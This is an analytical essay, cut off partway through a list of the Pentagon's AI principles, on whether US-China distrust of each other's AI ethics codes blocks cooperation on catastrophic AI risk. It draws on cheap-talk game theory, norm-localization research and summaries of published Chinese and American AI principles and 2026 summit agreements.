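# Does distrust of each other's AI ethics codes block US-China cooperation on catastrophic AI risk?

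## The question and the background it needs

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2019 each has published principles for how people should build and use it. The principles have much in common, but officials and scholars on each side often dismiss the other's as empty talk, propaganda or a cover for rivalry. This distrust matters most for the gravest dangers of AI, which would hurt both countries. If neither government believes what the other publishes about AI, can they still agree on anything that makes a catastrophe less likely?

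Events in November 2026 supported both answers. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and in an interview the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models and that American labs had to stay ahead of them. The US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips that same week.

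Chinese officials describe American policy in much the same way. After Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Each government treats the other's AI policy as a threat, yet the two still make agreements about AI.

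### Terms

An ethics code, or set of AI principles, is a published statement of how people should build and use AI, usually with no penalty for breaking it. An expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued one in 2019, with eight principles that include fairness, privacy and keeping AI safe and controllable. That year the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies; China has not endorsed them. The US government's 2023 framework for managing AI risk is more practical than either list but also voluntary. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) judged its effect untested. Critics can dismiss such documents as weak evidence of a government's intentions, because an insincere government could publish them as easily as a sincere one.

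Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable harm. Xiao sorts the dangers of advanced AI into three groups, borrowed from the International AI Safety Report, a review by scientists from many countries:

- Misuse is harm that someone intends. Xiao has terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors in mind. Biological misuse, the use of AI to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin, belongs here.
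- Malfunction is harm that nobody intends. Its extreme form is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.
- Systemic risk comes from the spread of AI through a whole society. Xiao's examples are jobs, education and the protection of children, which are serious matters but mostly not catastrophic ones.

Distrust can make these risks worse as well as harder to manage. Xiao describes how a government could mistake a false warning, or a cyber operation that an AI system started by accident, for a deliberate attack. A government that already expects hostility has less reason to wait for an explanation, so a technical fault could set off retaliation.

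Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments, and only they can commit a state. Track II talks are unofficial talks between experts, often former officials, scholars or scientists. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials in a private capacity. The unofficial tracks are easier to keep going when relations are bad. Camp and Bachman cite a count of eight unofficial US-China dialogues on AI between 2022 and early 2024, only two of which concentrated on the safety of the most advanced models. They also complain that most participants are foreign-policy and military people, with few engineers or company staff. This shortage is a problem because companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments hold the power to act on it, a split Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap".

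### Who speaks for each side

"Washington" and "Beijing" are shorthand for a crowd of offices, and their statements differ a lot in what they commit anyone to.

In the United States, the White House sets the general line on AI through executive orders, fact sheets and the president's remarks. An executive order binds federal agencies, but the next president can cancel it. Joe Biden signed an order on safe AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. A Chinese official could therefore believe that American AI principles are sincere and still discount them because they may not outlast an election.

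The Commerce Department has two conflicting roles. Its standards institute wrote the voluntary risk framework, and the department also writes the chip restrictions, which companies must obey. The State Department handles diplomatic texts, such as a 2023 declaration on responsible military use of AI that 55 countries endorsed and China did not.

In 2026 the Treasury became the most prominent American voice on AI talks with China, an unusual role for a finance ministry, probably because the talks were to be held alongside trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have disagreed publicly over chip restrictions, so Treasury statements don't always predict what Commerce will do. The president's own remarks don't always make US policy clear either. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports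 that in September Trump agreed with Xi on an alert system for AI incidents but also said he was reluctant to add guardrails.

The US and Chinese governments also use different names for the same dialogue, which can mislead readers. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) compares the two governments' September announcements, in which the White House called it the "SI Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue".

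In China, the top leader's speeches set the policy direction for everyone else. The Foreign Ministry publishes the papers that foreigners read most, including a 2022 position paper on AI ethics and the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, but it does not regulate Chinese companies. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, does most of that, and its rules are binding. Standards committees turn broad aims into technical documents, which are often voluntary, though regulators can draw on them later.

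China's state-linked think tanks and university centres cannot make commitments for the government, but they can say things that a ministry would not. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in September 2026 that Beijing had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the new dialogue. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) were more optimistic after the Beijing summit in May and called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. An American reader who quotes either text as Chinese policy will misjudge what Beijing has promised.

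The officials involved have also changed. When the two governments held their first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent people from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from the Foreign Ministry, the Cyberspace Administration, three other ministries and agencies, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The first AI dialogue of 2026 took place within trade consultations, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Both presidents listen to their trade officials, which is an advantage, but these officials do not test AI models or command armed forces, so other people would have to carry out much of what they agree.

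### What "distrust blocks cooperation" can mean

People who say that distrust blocks cooperation may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Read literally, the phrase means that no agreement is possible while the distrust lasts. This is already false, because Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September 2026. Nobody would describe either year as a time of trust. Anyone who replies that these agreements are only words accepts that agreement is possible and is disputing what agreements are worth.

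A more careful claim is that the two governments can agree, but only on narrow points and without any way to check that the other side complies. The Shenzhen agreement fits this claim so far. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports only that Xi called in general terms for AI to remain under human control. One agreement with working inspections, or a broad one that both sides visibly carried out, would be strong evidence against this claim.

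The last possibility is that distrust of ethics codes hardly matters, because other disputes decide the outcome first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* gives this view some support. It analyzes the May summit and concludes that the new trade arrangements left the hardest questions "outside the room", among them advanced chips, AI, Taiwan and export controls. The two governments did take up AI four months later, through those same trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remarks also support this view. In June he named a Chinese lead in AI as the main danger for America (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). An official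 who believes this would want to limit China's access to chips even if every Chinese ethics code were sincere.

This claim is the hardest to test, since we can't observe how the two governments would have acted in 2026 if they had believed each other's principles. But we can check whether ethics codes come up in the reasons officials give when they refuse, delay or break off talks.

All three claims also assume that distrust pushes governments apart, but sometimes it gives them a reason to meet. In July 2026, former US officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

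### Distrust of the code and distrust of the state

Two kinds of distrust are easy to confuse. A reader may distrust the code itself, doubting that it describes or restrains what its author does. A reader may also distrust the state behind the code, thinking that the other government means harm or would exploit any cooperation for its own gain.

Distrust of a country's AI ethics code and distrust of its motives can exist separately. A Chinese analyst might accept that American companies take their government's risk framework seriously and still see the chip restrictions as an attempt to hold China back. An American analyst might think China's principles are for show and still be confident that Beijing does not want terrorists to have a new pathogen. The American analyst has room to cooperate because both countries share that interest, even if the code is insincere. A better American code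 would not ease the Chinese analyst's distrust, which comes from the chip restrictions.

In the March essay *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) focuses on distrust between the two states. Xiao argues that they share many worries about AI, but that neither is confident the other will act with restraint. Americans increasingly see Chinese AI as a systemic challenge, while many in China see the American-led system of rules and alliances as a tool of containment. Each proposal for cooperation is therefore judged first on political grounds, by whether it helps the other side.

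Xiao adds that Western security experts often expect rules and transparency to produce trust over time, while Chinese diplomacy more commonly treats trust as a condition for cooperating. If that is right, an American offer to start with inspections and build trust from there could strike Beijing as backwards. This is one scholar's generalisation, though, and Beijing's conduct since then fits it only loosely, since China agreed to the incident channel in September without waiting for trust to develop. Xiao advises the two countries to set the question aside and cooperate on limited technical matters, such as sharing information about accidents, which do not require shared values.

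Limited rules of this sort may also spread more widely than whole codes. Local officials and experts can adapt a foreign rule to their own beliefs and practices, a process the political scientist Amitav Acharya named norm localization.

### Timeline, 2019 to December 2026

The entries up to January 2025 rest mainly on Camp and Bachman. Those for 2026 draw on Xiao's September article, AsiaOne, Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). There is a long gap in the middle because the two governments went more than two years after Geneva without another official dialogue on AI.

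- 2019: A Chinese government expert committee publishes eight AI principles.
- 2019: The United States endorses the OECD's AI principles.
- 2019: The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University begin an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security.
- 2022: The United States, Britain and France commit to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- November 2022: China's Foreign Ministry publishes its position paper on AI ethics.
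- 2023: The US standards institute publishes its voluntary AI risk framework.
- October 2023: China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative.
- October 2023: Biden signs an executive order on safe AI.
- November 2023: Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, at a summit in Britain.
- November 2023: China declines to join the US-led declaration on military AI.
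- November 2023: Biden and Xi, meeting in California, call for government talks on AI safety.
- March 2024: China co-sponsors an American resolution on AI at the United Nations.
- May 2024: Officials hold the first US-China government dialogue on AI, in Geneva.
- July 2024: The United States supports a Chinese resolution on AI at the United Nations.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons.
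- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi, meeting in Beijing, agree to start a new government dialogue on AI.
- June 2026: Trump issues an executive order and a memorandum on AI security.
- July 2026: Xi calls in Shanghai for AI to stay under human control.
- September 2026: Officials hold the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, in the United States.
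- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits Washington, and the two governments agree on a channel for AI incidents.
- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- 20 November 2026: Bessent announces the agreement on humans in military AI decisions.
- Mid-December 2026: Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit in Miami.

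## Why states discount each other's principles, and how rules spread anyway

A government can doubt a rival's AI principles without being hostile, because an insincere government could publish the same principles just as easily. Economists call such statements "cheap talk" and have worked out fairly exactly when a listener should believe them. Cheap talk can sometimes be credible, depending on what the speaker stands to gain. This doesn't fully explain why states sometimes adopt rules from countries they distrust. Political scientists have studied how that happens, though mostly in states smaller than the US and China.

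### When to believe a statement that costs nothing

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define the term as a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be checked by the listener, but may still change what the listener believes. Their example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability when the company does not, shows that whether the same words are credible depends on the speaker's incentives. If Sally would be happiest in whichever job suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask her. But if she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so the company would learn nothing from her claim.

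Rivals usually have some interests in common and some in conflict. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a value on a scale and reports on it to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither party could do better by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the scale into ranges and reveals only which range the value falls in.

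Farrell and Rabin use Sally again to explain why. If her ability is t, she would like the company to believe it is t + b, where b is a modest exaggeration. If the company took precise claims at face value, she would inflate hers, and if it marked them down, she would inflate them further. But if the company recognises only a few broad grades, the smallest lie she can tell is to overstate her ability by a whole grade, which could put her in a job she can't do. So she reports her grade truthfully. The larger b is, the broader the grades have to be. According to *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, parties with fully common interests can tell each other everything, while talk between parties with directly opposed interests conveys no information.

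In this model, vague AI ethics codes may still mean something, despite the common complaint that they don't. Two governments that share some fears and compete over most other things would be expected to write vaguely. China's 2019 principle that AI should be safe and controllable could be a truthful report of a broad preference, even though a precise Chinese statement about military AI would deserve more suspicion. The model applies only partly, because it deals with facts the sender already knows, while ethics codes are largely about future conduct.

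Farrell and Rabin also argue that it can always be rational to ignore cheap talk. If the listener pays no attention, the speaker has no reason to say anything informative, so the listener is right not to pay attention. They find this outcome absurd where interests agree, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. The outcome is easier to imagine between Washington and Beijing. Officials who expect propaganda have little reason to read the other side's documents closely, and if drafters don't expect a careful foreign reader, they have little reason to make the text match policy.

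### Aumann's objection to promises

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Saying "I'm going to the Italian place" to a friend who wants to eat together passes both tests. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma fails both, because each player does better by cheating whatever the other does.

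In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the mathematician Robert Aumann discussed promises that pass only one test. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters each choose between a stag and rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing, because 9 beats 8. But a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to hunt the stag, because 8 beats 7, and so makes the same promise.

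A government that gains from its rival's restraint will promise restraint whatever it intends. Aumann concluded that such promises carry no information. Farrell and Rabin found his argument strong but suspected that talk would still help the hunters in a stag hunt game cooperate a good deal.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the disagreement with 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. The volunteers played ten rounds for money, with a new opponent each time. In half the sessions, they first announced their intended choices, knowing the announcements weren't binding. Some played a version of the stag hunt. Others played a nearly identical game in which the safe choice paid the same whatever the opponent did, so a player who planned to choose it had nothing to gain by misleading the opponent.

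Players made much the same promises in both games, and by the fourth round 88% of announcements were for the cooperative choice. When both players had promised to cooperate, they kept their word more than 96% of the time in the game without a motive to mislead, but less than half the time in the stag hunt. Talking raised the share of pairs who both cooperated from 2% to 70% in the first game, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in the stag hunt. It also raised mismatches in the stag hunt from 27% to 47% of outcomes, so some players evidently believed a promise and lost money by it.

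So Farrell and Rabin were right that talk would help, and Aumann was closer on how much. Strangers playing for a few pounds are a poor stand-in for governments, which deal with each other for decades and can punish a broken promise. In a Nobel lecture in 2005, Aumann argued that long-term interaction can produce cooperation and trust even among selfish players. But punishment works only if somebody notices the breach and there is still time to respond. With advanced AI, a government could hide some of its work, and a single breach might cause the catastrophe that the promise was meant to prevent.

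### A game of restraint between two states

A small model shows where distrust matters and where it doesn't. Two governments each choose to restrain themselves in some area of AI or to race. Each government's payoff is one of four numbers:

- R, if both restrain.
- T, if it races while the other restrains.
- P, if both race.
- S, if it restrains while the other races.

Let p be the chance, in one government's estimate, that the other will restrain. Restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. If R exceeds T and P exceeds S, restraint pays whenever

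p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The top of the fraction is the loss from restraining alone. The bottom is that loss plus the gain from joining the other side in restraint. The payoffs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| R | T | P | S | When restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | p is at least 2/3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | p is at least 1/3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | At any p |
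| 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | At no p |

Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to race or show restraint. Its expected payoff from racing is 2.5 in each of the first three rows. When S is 0, its expected payoff from restraint is 2, so it races. When S is 1.5, restraint yields 2.75, so it chooses restraint even though it is just as unsure of its rival. In Aumann's stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice only if the other player is more than 7/8 likely to cooperate, which helps to explain why the Manchester players were so nervous.

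A broad ethics code tends to resemble the top row. If one government slowed down its AI industry for safety and the other did not, the first could fall behind in both commerce and defence, so S is low and the government needs a lot of confidence before it starts. A broad code also contains many duties, and a single burdensome one can lead a government to reject the whole code. Narrow rules can have a much higher S. Preventing biological misuse may come close to the third row, because a government that stops its own country's AI models from helping to make a pathogen protects its own people even if the rival does nothing.

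Trust in the other side's code can change the decision only in the first two rows. In the third row, the government holds back regardless. In the last row, it races even if it is certain that the other side will hold back. Treasury Secretary Bessent seemed to believe that T exceeds R when he warned in September about losing the AI race. If so, the obstacle to cooperation is the prize for winning.

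Aumann's objection still applies to narrow rules. In every row T is larger than P, so each government benefits from the other's restraint and would promise its own to get it, whether or not it meant to keep the promise. An American promise to prevent biological misuse is therefore no more informative than a general promise to be ethical, but it is safer to accept because less depends on it.

If each government benefits from restraint whatever the value of p, however, both would restrain without an agreement, and signing one would add little beyond shared methods and perhaps some speed. An agreement helps most with rules like those in the second row, where a government that restrains alone is slightly worse off and modest reassurance is enough. The two governments may also face different payoffs. A limit on some military use of AI could be a small sacrifice for the country that is ahead and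 a large one for the country trying to catch up, and then the more reluctant government decides the outcome.

### Costly signals and checking

A government can make its claims more believable to a rival by sending a costly signal, an action that an insincere government would find too burdensome to copy. The standard example in economics, which Farrell and Rabin mention, is an able worker who gets more education than a less able one would be willing to endure. The action must be harder for an insincere government than for a sincere one. A grand AI safety summit is expensive, but a government that plans to ignore its conclusions can afford one just as easily. Penalties on a country's own leading AI companies are more convincing, because a government that mainly wanted to win the AI race would find them painful.

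Verification can partly replace costly signals. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to statements that the listener can verify, where a speaker may stay silent but cannot lie. Many ethics codes probably fall between these extremes. A code moves away from pure cheap talk if domestic regulators start to enforce it, but a foreign reader who looks only at the published text will miss the change. An American executive order is a stronger signal than a list of principles, but only while a rival expects it to last.

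The most persuasive signals can harm sincere governments too. Inspectors who could confirm that a laboratory was following safety rules might also learn how its models work. Refusing to admit them is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, since a government might follow the rules and still want to keep its secrets.

### How a foreign rule becomes a local one

All of this assumes that each government's preferences stay fixed and that it judges a rule by what the other side will do. Rules also spread when people inside a country decide they want them and adapt them to fit. Acharya calls this localization in *How Ideas Spread* (2004). He took the concept from historians of Southeast Asia, who had found that the region's rulers chose to borrow Indian ideas about kingship, keeping the parts that raised their own authority and leaving the rest.

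Acharya sets out four stages, each with a condition for getting through it.

1. Resistance. Local actors fear that the outside norm will damage what they already have. They become more open to it if parts of the existing order have stopped working while the rest remains strong and legitimate.
2. Local initiative. Insiders take up the idea and present it as valuable at home. They need credibility, and their audience must not see them as stooges of outsiders.
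3. Grafting and pruning. The insiders attach the new norm to an older local one and cut away what clashes. There has to be an older norm that is close enough to attach it to.
4. Amplification. New practices and institutions grow out of the mixture, with the local influence still plain to see. This works best if the borrowing also wins wider recognition for local ideas.

He tested the scheme on two proposals put to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. The one that succeeded began as "common security", a European idea from the Cold War that rivals should seek safety together, through dialogue and arms control. Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed an Asian institution modelled on Europe's security conference. ASEAN governments disliked these proposals at first, partly because they all came from outsiders. The governments also avoided military cooperation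 among themselves, had a policy of keeping outside powers at a distance, and preferred informal consensus to binding obligations.

Think tanks changed how the idea was received. ASEAN-ISIS, a network of institutes from five ASEAN countries, had for years brought Asian and Western scholars and policymakers together in unofficial "Track II" meetings. Through exchanges with Western scholars, it helped recast the idea as "cooperative security". The new version still included all powers and rejected deterrence, but it dropped the legal obligations and the link to countries' domestic politics. In 1991 the network published its own proposals, which made an outside idea look like a local initiative. The network could also appeal to existing habits, since ASEAN had never organised itself as a military alliance. The ASEAN Regional Forum first met in 1994, with ASEAN in charge and both China and the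 United States taking part.

The proposal that failed was "flexible engagement", which Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, put forward after the 1997 financial crisis. He wanted ASEAN members to be able to comment on one another's domestic affairs when these affected their neighbours, and he removed any mention of coercion or sanctions. The proposal still went against non-interference, which most members regarded as the reason they had not fought each other. It had no older regional norm to build on, and ASEAN-ISIS was too divided to campaign for it. Other governments saw Pitsuwan, and the Malaysian politician Anwar Ibrahim, who had suggested a similar idea, as agents of a Western agenda. Pitsuwan dropped the term in July 1998, and ASEAN ended up with an informal system for monitoring the region's economies and a crisis mechanism that existed mostly on paper.

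Acharya makes a good case that power cannot explain this pattern, because the United States at first opposed the proposal that succeeded, while the one that failed was closer to what Western governments wanted. He is less convincing against the explanation from domestic politics, that authoritarian governments rejected flexible engagement because it threatened them. He replies that ASEAN's norm of non-interference already protected such governments by design. That may be true, but if a norm includes the interests of those who hold it, it is very hard to tell whether the norm or the interest led them to reject the proposal. His better evidence is that Thailand and the Philippines stayed with the consensus even though they had wanted reform.

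The successful case also had a drawback that matters a great deal for AI. Europe's arrangements included intrusive verification, but the Asian forum's confidence-building measures were voluntary and had no inspections. Dropping the stricter provisions made the idea acceptable. Localization can therefore spread a rule by removing the provisions that would let rivals check on each other. This hardly matters for a rule that is worth following at any p, but if a rule needs a high p, the weaker version could be popular and still leave both sides unprotected.

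### Does the theory fit two great powers?

Acharya wrote about a regional group that received ideas from outside, but the United States and China both expect to write the rules. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, studied Chinese documents from 2010 to 2023 and interviewed Chinese officials and experts. They found that Beijing uses incentives and persuasion to promote its own norms for cyberspace, though mostly in existing international forums and with modest ambitions to change the overall system. Borrowing openly from the main rival would tend to raise the rival's prestige, which is the opposite of what Acharya's last stage requires. As a local champion of outside ideas, a Thai foreign minister could look like an agent of the West, and an American expert who promotes a Chinese rule, or a Chinese expert who promotes an American one, has an audience that is even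 harder to persuade.

It is also unclear who would localize a rule. Zhang (2025), in *Different fields, different appropriateness?*, argues that China's ideas about proper AI governance form separately in security, technology and diplomacy, with different people dominant in each. Chinese engineers might adopt a rule that never reaches the armed forces. The American government is not much more unified than China's.

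Still, Acharya's own article contains some evidence that great powers can do this. He cites research on how the idea of non-provocative defence spread to the Soviet Union, where supporters in the defence community revived a defensive tradition from Soviet history to avoid seeming to copy the West. China and the United States also both accepted the ASEAN Regional Forum after resisting it. China had feared that its neighbours would unite against it over territory, and it accepted the forum largely because the United States would have no privileged role there. This suggests that either power accepts a rule more easily when a third party has rewritten it, which would favour texts from the United Nations or international panels of scientists over drafts from Washington or Beijing.

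Recent work on AI itself supports part of this. *Neither convergence nor resistance* (Carrozza, 2026) compares how Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines handled the norms that came with Chinese digital infrastructure. Technical rules on cybersecurity converged on Western-derived standards with minimal local change, while AI ethics became a balanced mixture of foreign and domestic ideas. These are smaller states choosing between larger ones, so the finding applies only loosely to the United States and China.

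Chen and Gao, following earlier scholars, divide a norm into a problem, a value and a behaviour. This division helps explain why one state can adopt part of another's norm. Two governments could agree that losing control of AI is a problem and that a person should be able to shut a system down, while one justifies this by individual rights and the other by social stability. The division also supports the argument that practical agreement can come before agreement on values.

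### What contact and expertise can do

*Social States* (Johnston, 2007) is closer to the present case because it covers China itself. Johnston followed Chinese diplomats in four settings between 1980 and 2000: the Conference on Disarmament, the nuclear test ban, the convention on conventional weapons and the ASEAN Regional Forum. He looked for three processes. In mimicking, a newcomer copies what the others do because it has no better guide. In social influence, a state conforms to gain approval or avoid embarrassment. In persuasion, its officials change their minds. He concluded that growing contact in these institutions led Chinese officials to accept commitments that were more cooperative and put more limits on China.

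Of the ways rules spread between states, only persuasion requires anyone to be convinced. In a review of Johnston's book, Foot stresses his point that behaviour can move towards a group's norms without any change in belief. Even if a Chinese or American delegation still regards the other country's ethics code as propaganda, it might avoid being the one that blocks a sensible safety rule in front of ninety other governments.

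The evidence has gaps. In another review, *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, Olson (2012) notes that Johnston relied largely on anonymous interviews from 1996 to 2001, on a subject that Chinese secrecy makes hard to research. China also refused to sign the Ottawa Treaty against landmines, so contact did not always work. And Johnston asked only how institutions changed China, which is at most half the question today. China is no longer a novice in arms control, although every government is something of a newcomer to AI, and American officials would have to adjust as well.

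The nearest precedent is nuclear arms control between two rival superpowers, which Emanuel Adler examined in a 1992 study. He traced the idea to American strategists and scientists who had come to believe that some limits on weapons would make both sides safer. They persuaded their own government first. The idea then spread to the Soviet Union and became part of the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Such experts, who share an understanding of a technical problem and have influence with officials, are known as an epistemic community. ASEAN-ISIS played a similar role in Acharya's account.

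Adler's case shows that experts can spread a rule between governments that deeply distrust each other. It is harder to say how much credit the experts deserve, because both superpowers also had reason to avoid an expensive race in missile defences and could watch each other's missile sites by satellite. An AI model is much easier to hide than a missile site, so today's experts would have to supply ways to check compliance as well as ideas.

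### Telling localization from mimicry and shared interest

If China and the United States both adopt an AI safety rule, they may have localized it, copied it for show or because others had it, or simply wanted the same thing. The table lists signs of each that an outsider could look for.

| What to look for | Localization | Mimicry | Plain shared interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pushes for the rule | Respected insiders, who argue for it in domestic terms | Diplomats, often just before a summit or soon after others adopt it | Agencies responsible for the danger, with or without foreign contact |
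| The text | Keeps the core, ties it to an older domestic rule and drops what clashes | Follows the foreign wording closely | May differ a lot in wording while requiring the same actions |
| What changes in practice | An existing body takes on a new task or procedure | Very little: no staff, budget or penalties | Measures aimed at the danger, sometimes before any agreement |
| When foreign attention fades | The rule stays in use | The rule lapses | The rule lasts as long as the danger does |
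| When the rule becomes expensive | Officials defend it as their own and accept some cost | Officials ignore it quietly | Officials recalculate and may drop it |

The practical changes under localization come from Acharya, who looked for institutions that gained new tasks and tools while keeping their original goals. The other signs are inferences from the theories above, and real cases will mix them. Checkel, in *Why Comply?* (2001), observes that incentives and social learning each explain important parts of why states follow rules. Finnemore and Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), go further, arguing that norms and rational calculation cannot be separated in any politically important case. A government might copy a rule to please others, find it useful and later come to believe in it.

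Mimicry should be the easiest to spot, because an outsider can look for a budget, a responsible office and a record of use. Localization and shared interest are harder to tell apart. A government that keeps to a rule after its rival has broken it may be acting from conviction, but in the game above any government would do the same when S is higher than P. The better test is whether officials still defend the rule as part of how their own country does things once its disadvantages outweigh its benefits.

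## How Washington and Beijing read each other's AI principles

When American and Chinese critics discuss each other's AI principles, they object mainly to what the other government does alongside its promises, and seldom to the wording. Both countries have promised AI that is safe, fair and under human control, and hardly anyone objects to those goals. Americans point to surveillance, censorship and a Chinese campaign to write the world's rules, while Chinese writers point to chip restrictions and to groups of allies that exclude China.

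Most of these complaints describe real behaviour, but whether they make the principles worthless depends on the document. Some preceded binding rules or new institutions. Others changed nothing that an outsider can see, and the Pentagon has disowned part of its own code.

### Four Chinese documents

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, released the earliest of the four on 25 May 2019. According to BAAI's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and the endorsers included Tsinghua University, Peking University, national research institutes and an industry alliance. BAAI names no ministry as an endorser. Under the 15 principles, developers should make their systems more robust and controllable, and everyone should cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race". The principles also encourage research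 on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), Zeng said the principles showed "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". The endorsers put their reputations at stake by backing the principles, which don't commit the Chinese state.

*《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* ("Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released"), dated 25 September 2021, sets out six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. The code comes from the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, the expert body behind China's eight AI principles of 2019. Its clause on control is fairly concrete. People must be free to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction or halt a system at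 any time, so that 人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("AI is always under human control"). Suppliers must be ready to help if someone has to intervene. The code also applies to officials, because "managing" AI includes government planning and supervision, and one article forbids them to harm people's lawful rights through improper use of power.

Enforcement is the weak point of China's AI ethics norms. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with a note that the document specifies no means of enforcement and no punishments.

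The third text, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is a diplomatic statement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that the United Nations also circulated as a General Assembly document. It consists almost entirely of sentences that begin "we should", "we call on" or "we oppose". Some of them would suit any ethics code. The ministry says that developers should keep AI under human control, countries should work together against misuse by terrorists and criminal groups, and major powers should be "prudent and responsible" about military AI. Other sentences criticize American policy without naming the United States. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Much of the Initiative is uncontroversial, but it is a poor candidate for a joint statement because Washington could not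 endorse the whole text without condemning its own chip restrictions.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, by contrast, rests on a signed agreement between governments. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Belarus and Venezuela. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University. China has therefore taken on a headquarters and an institution to run. The ministry describes the organization's aims as cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no specific safety duties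 for members. An annual AI conference in Shanghai in July also produced an action plan on AI ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

### Three American documents

The Pentagon adopted its AI principles in February 2020, after an advisory board had spent 15 months on them. They apply to combat as well as office work. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) lists five:

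- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the department builds and uses.
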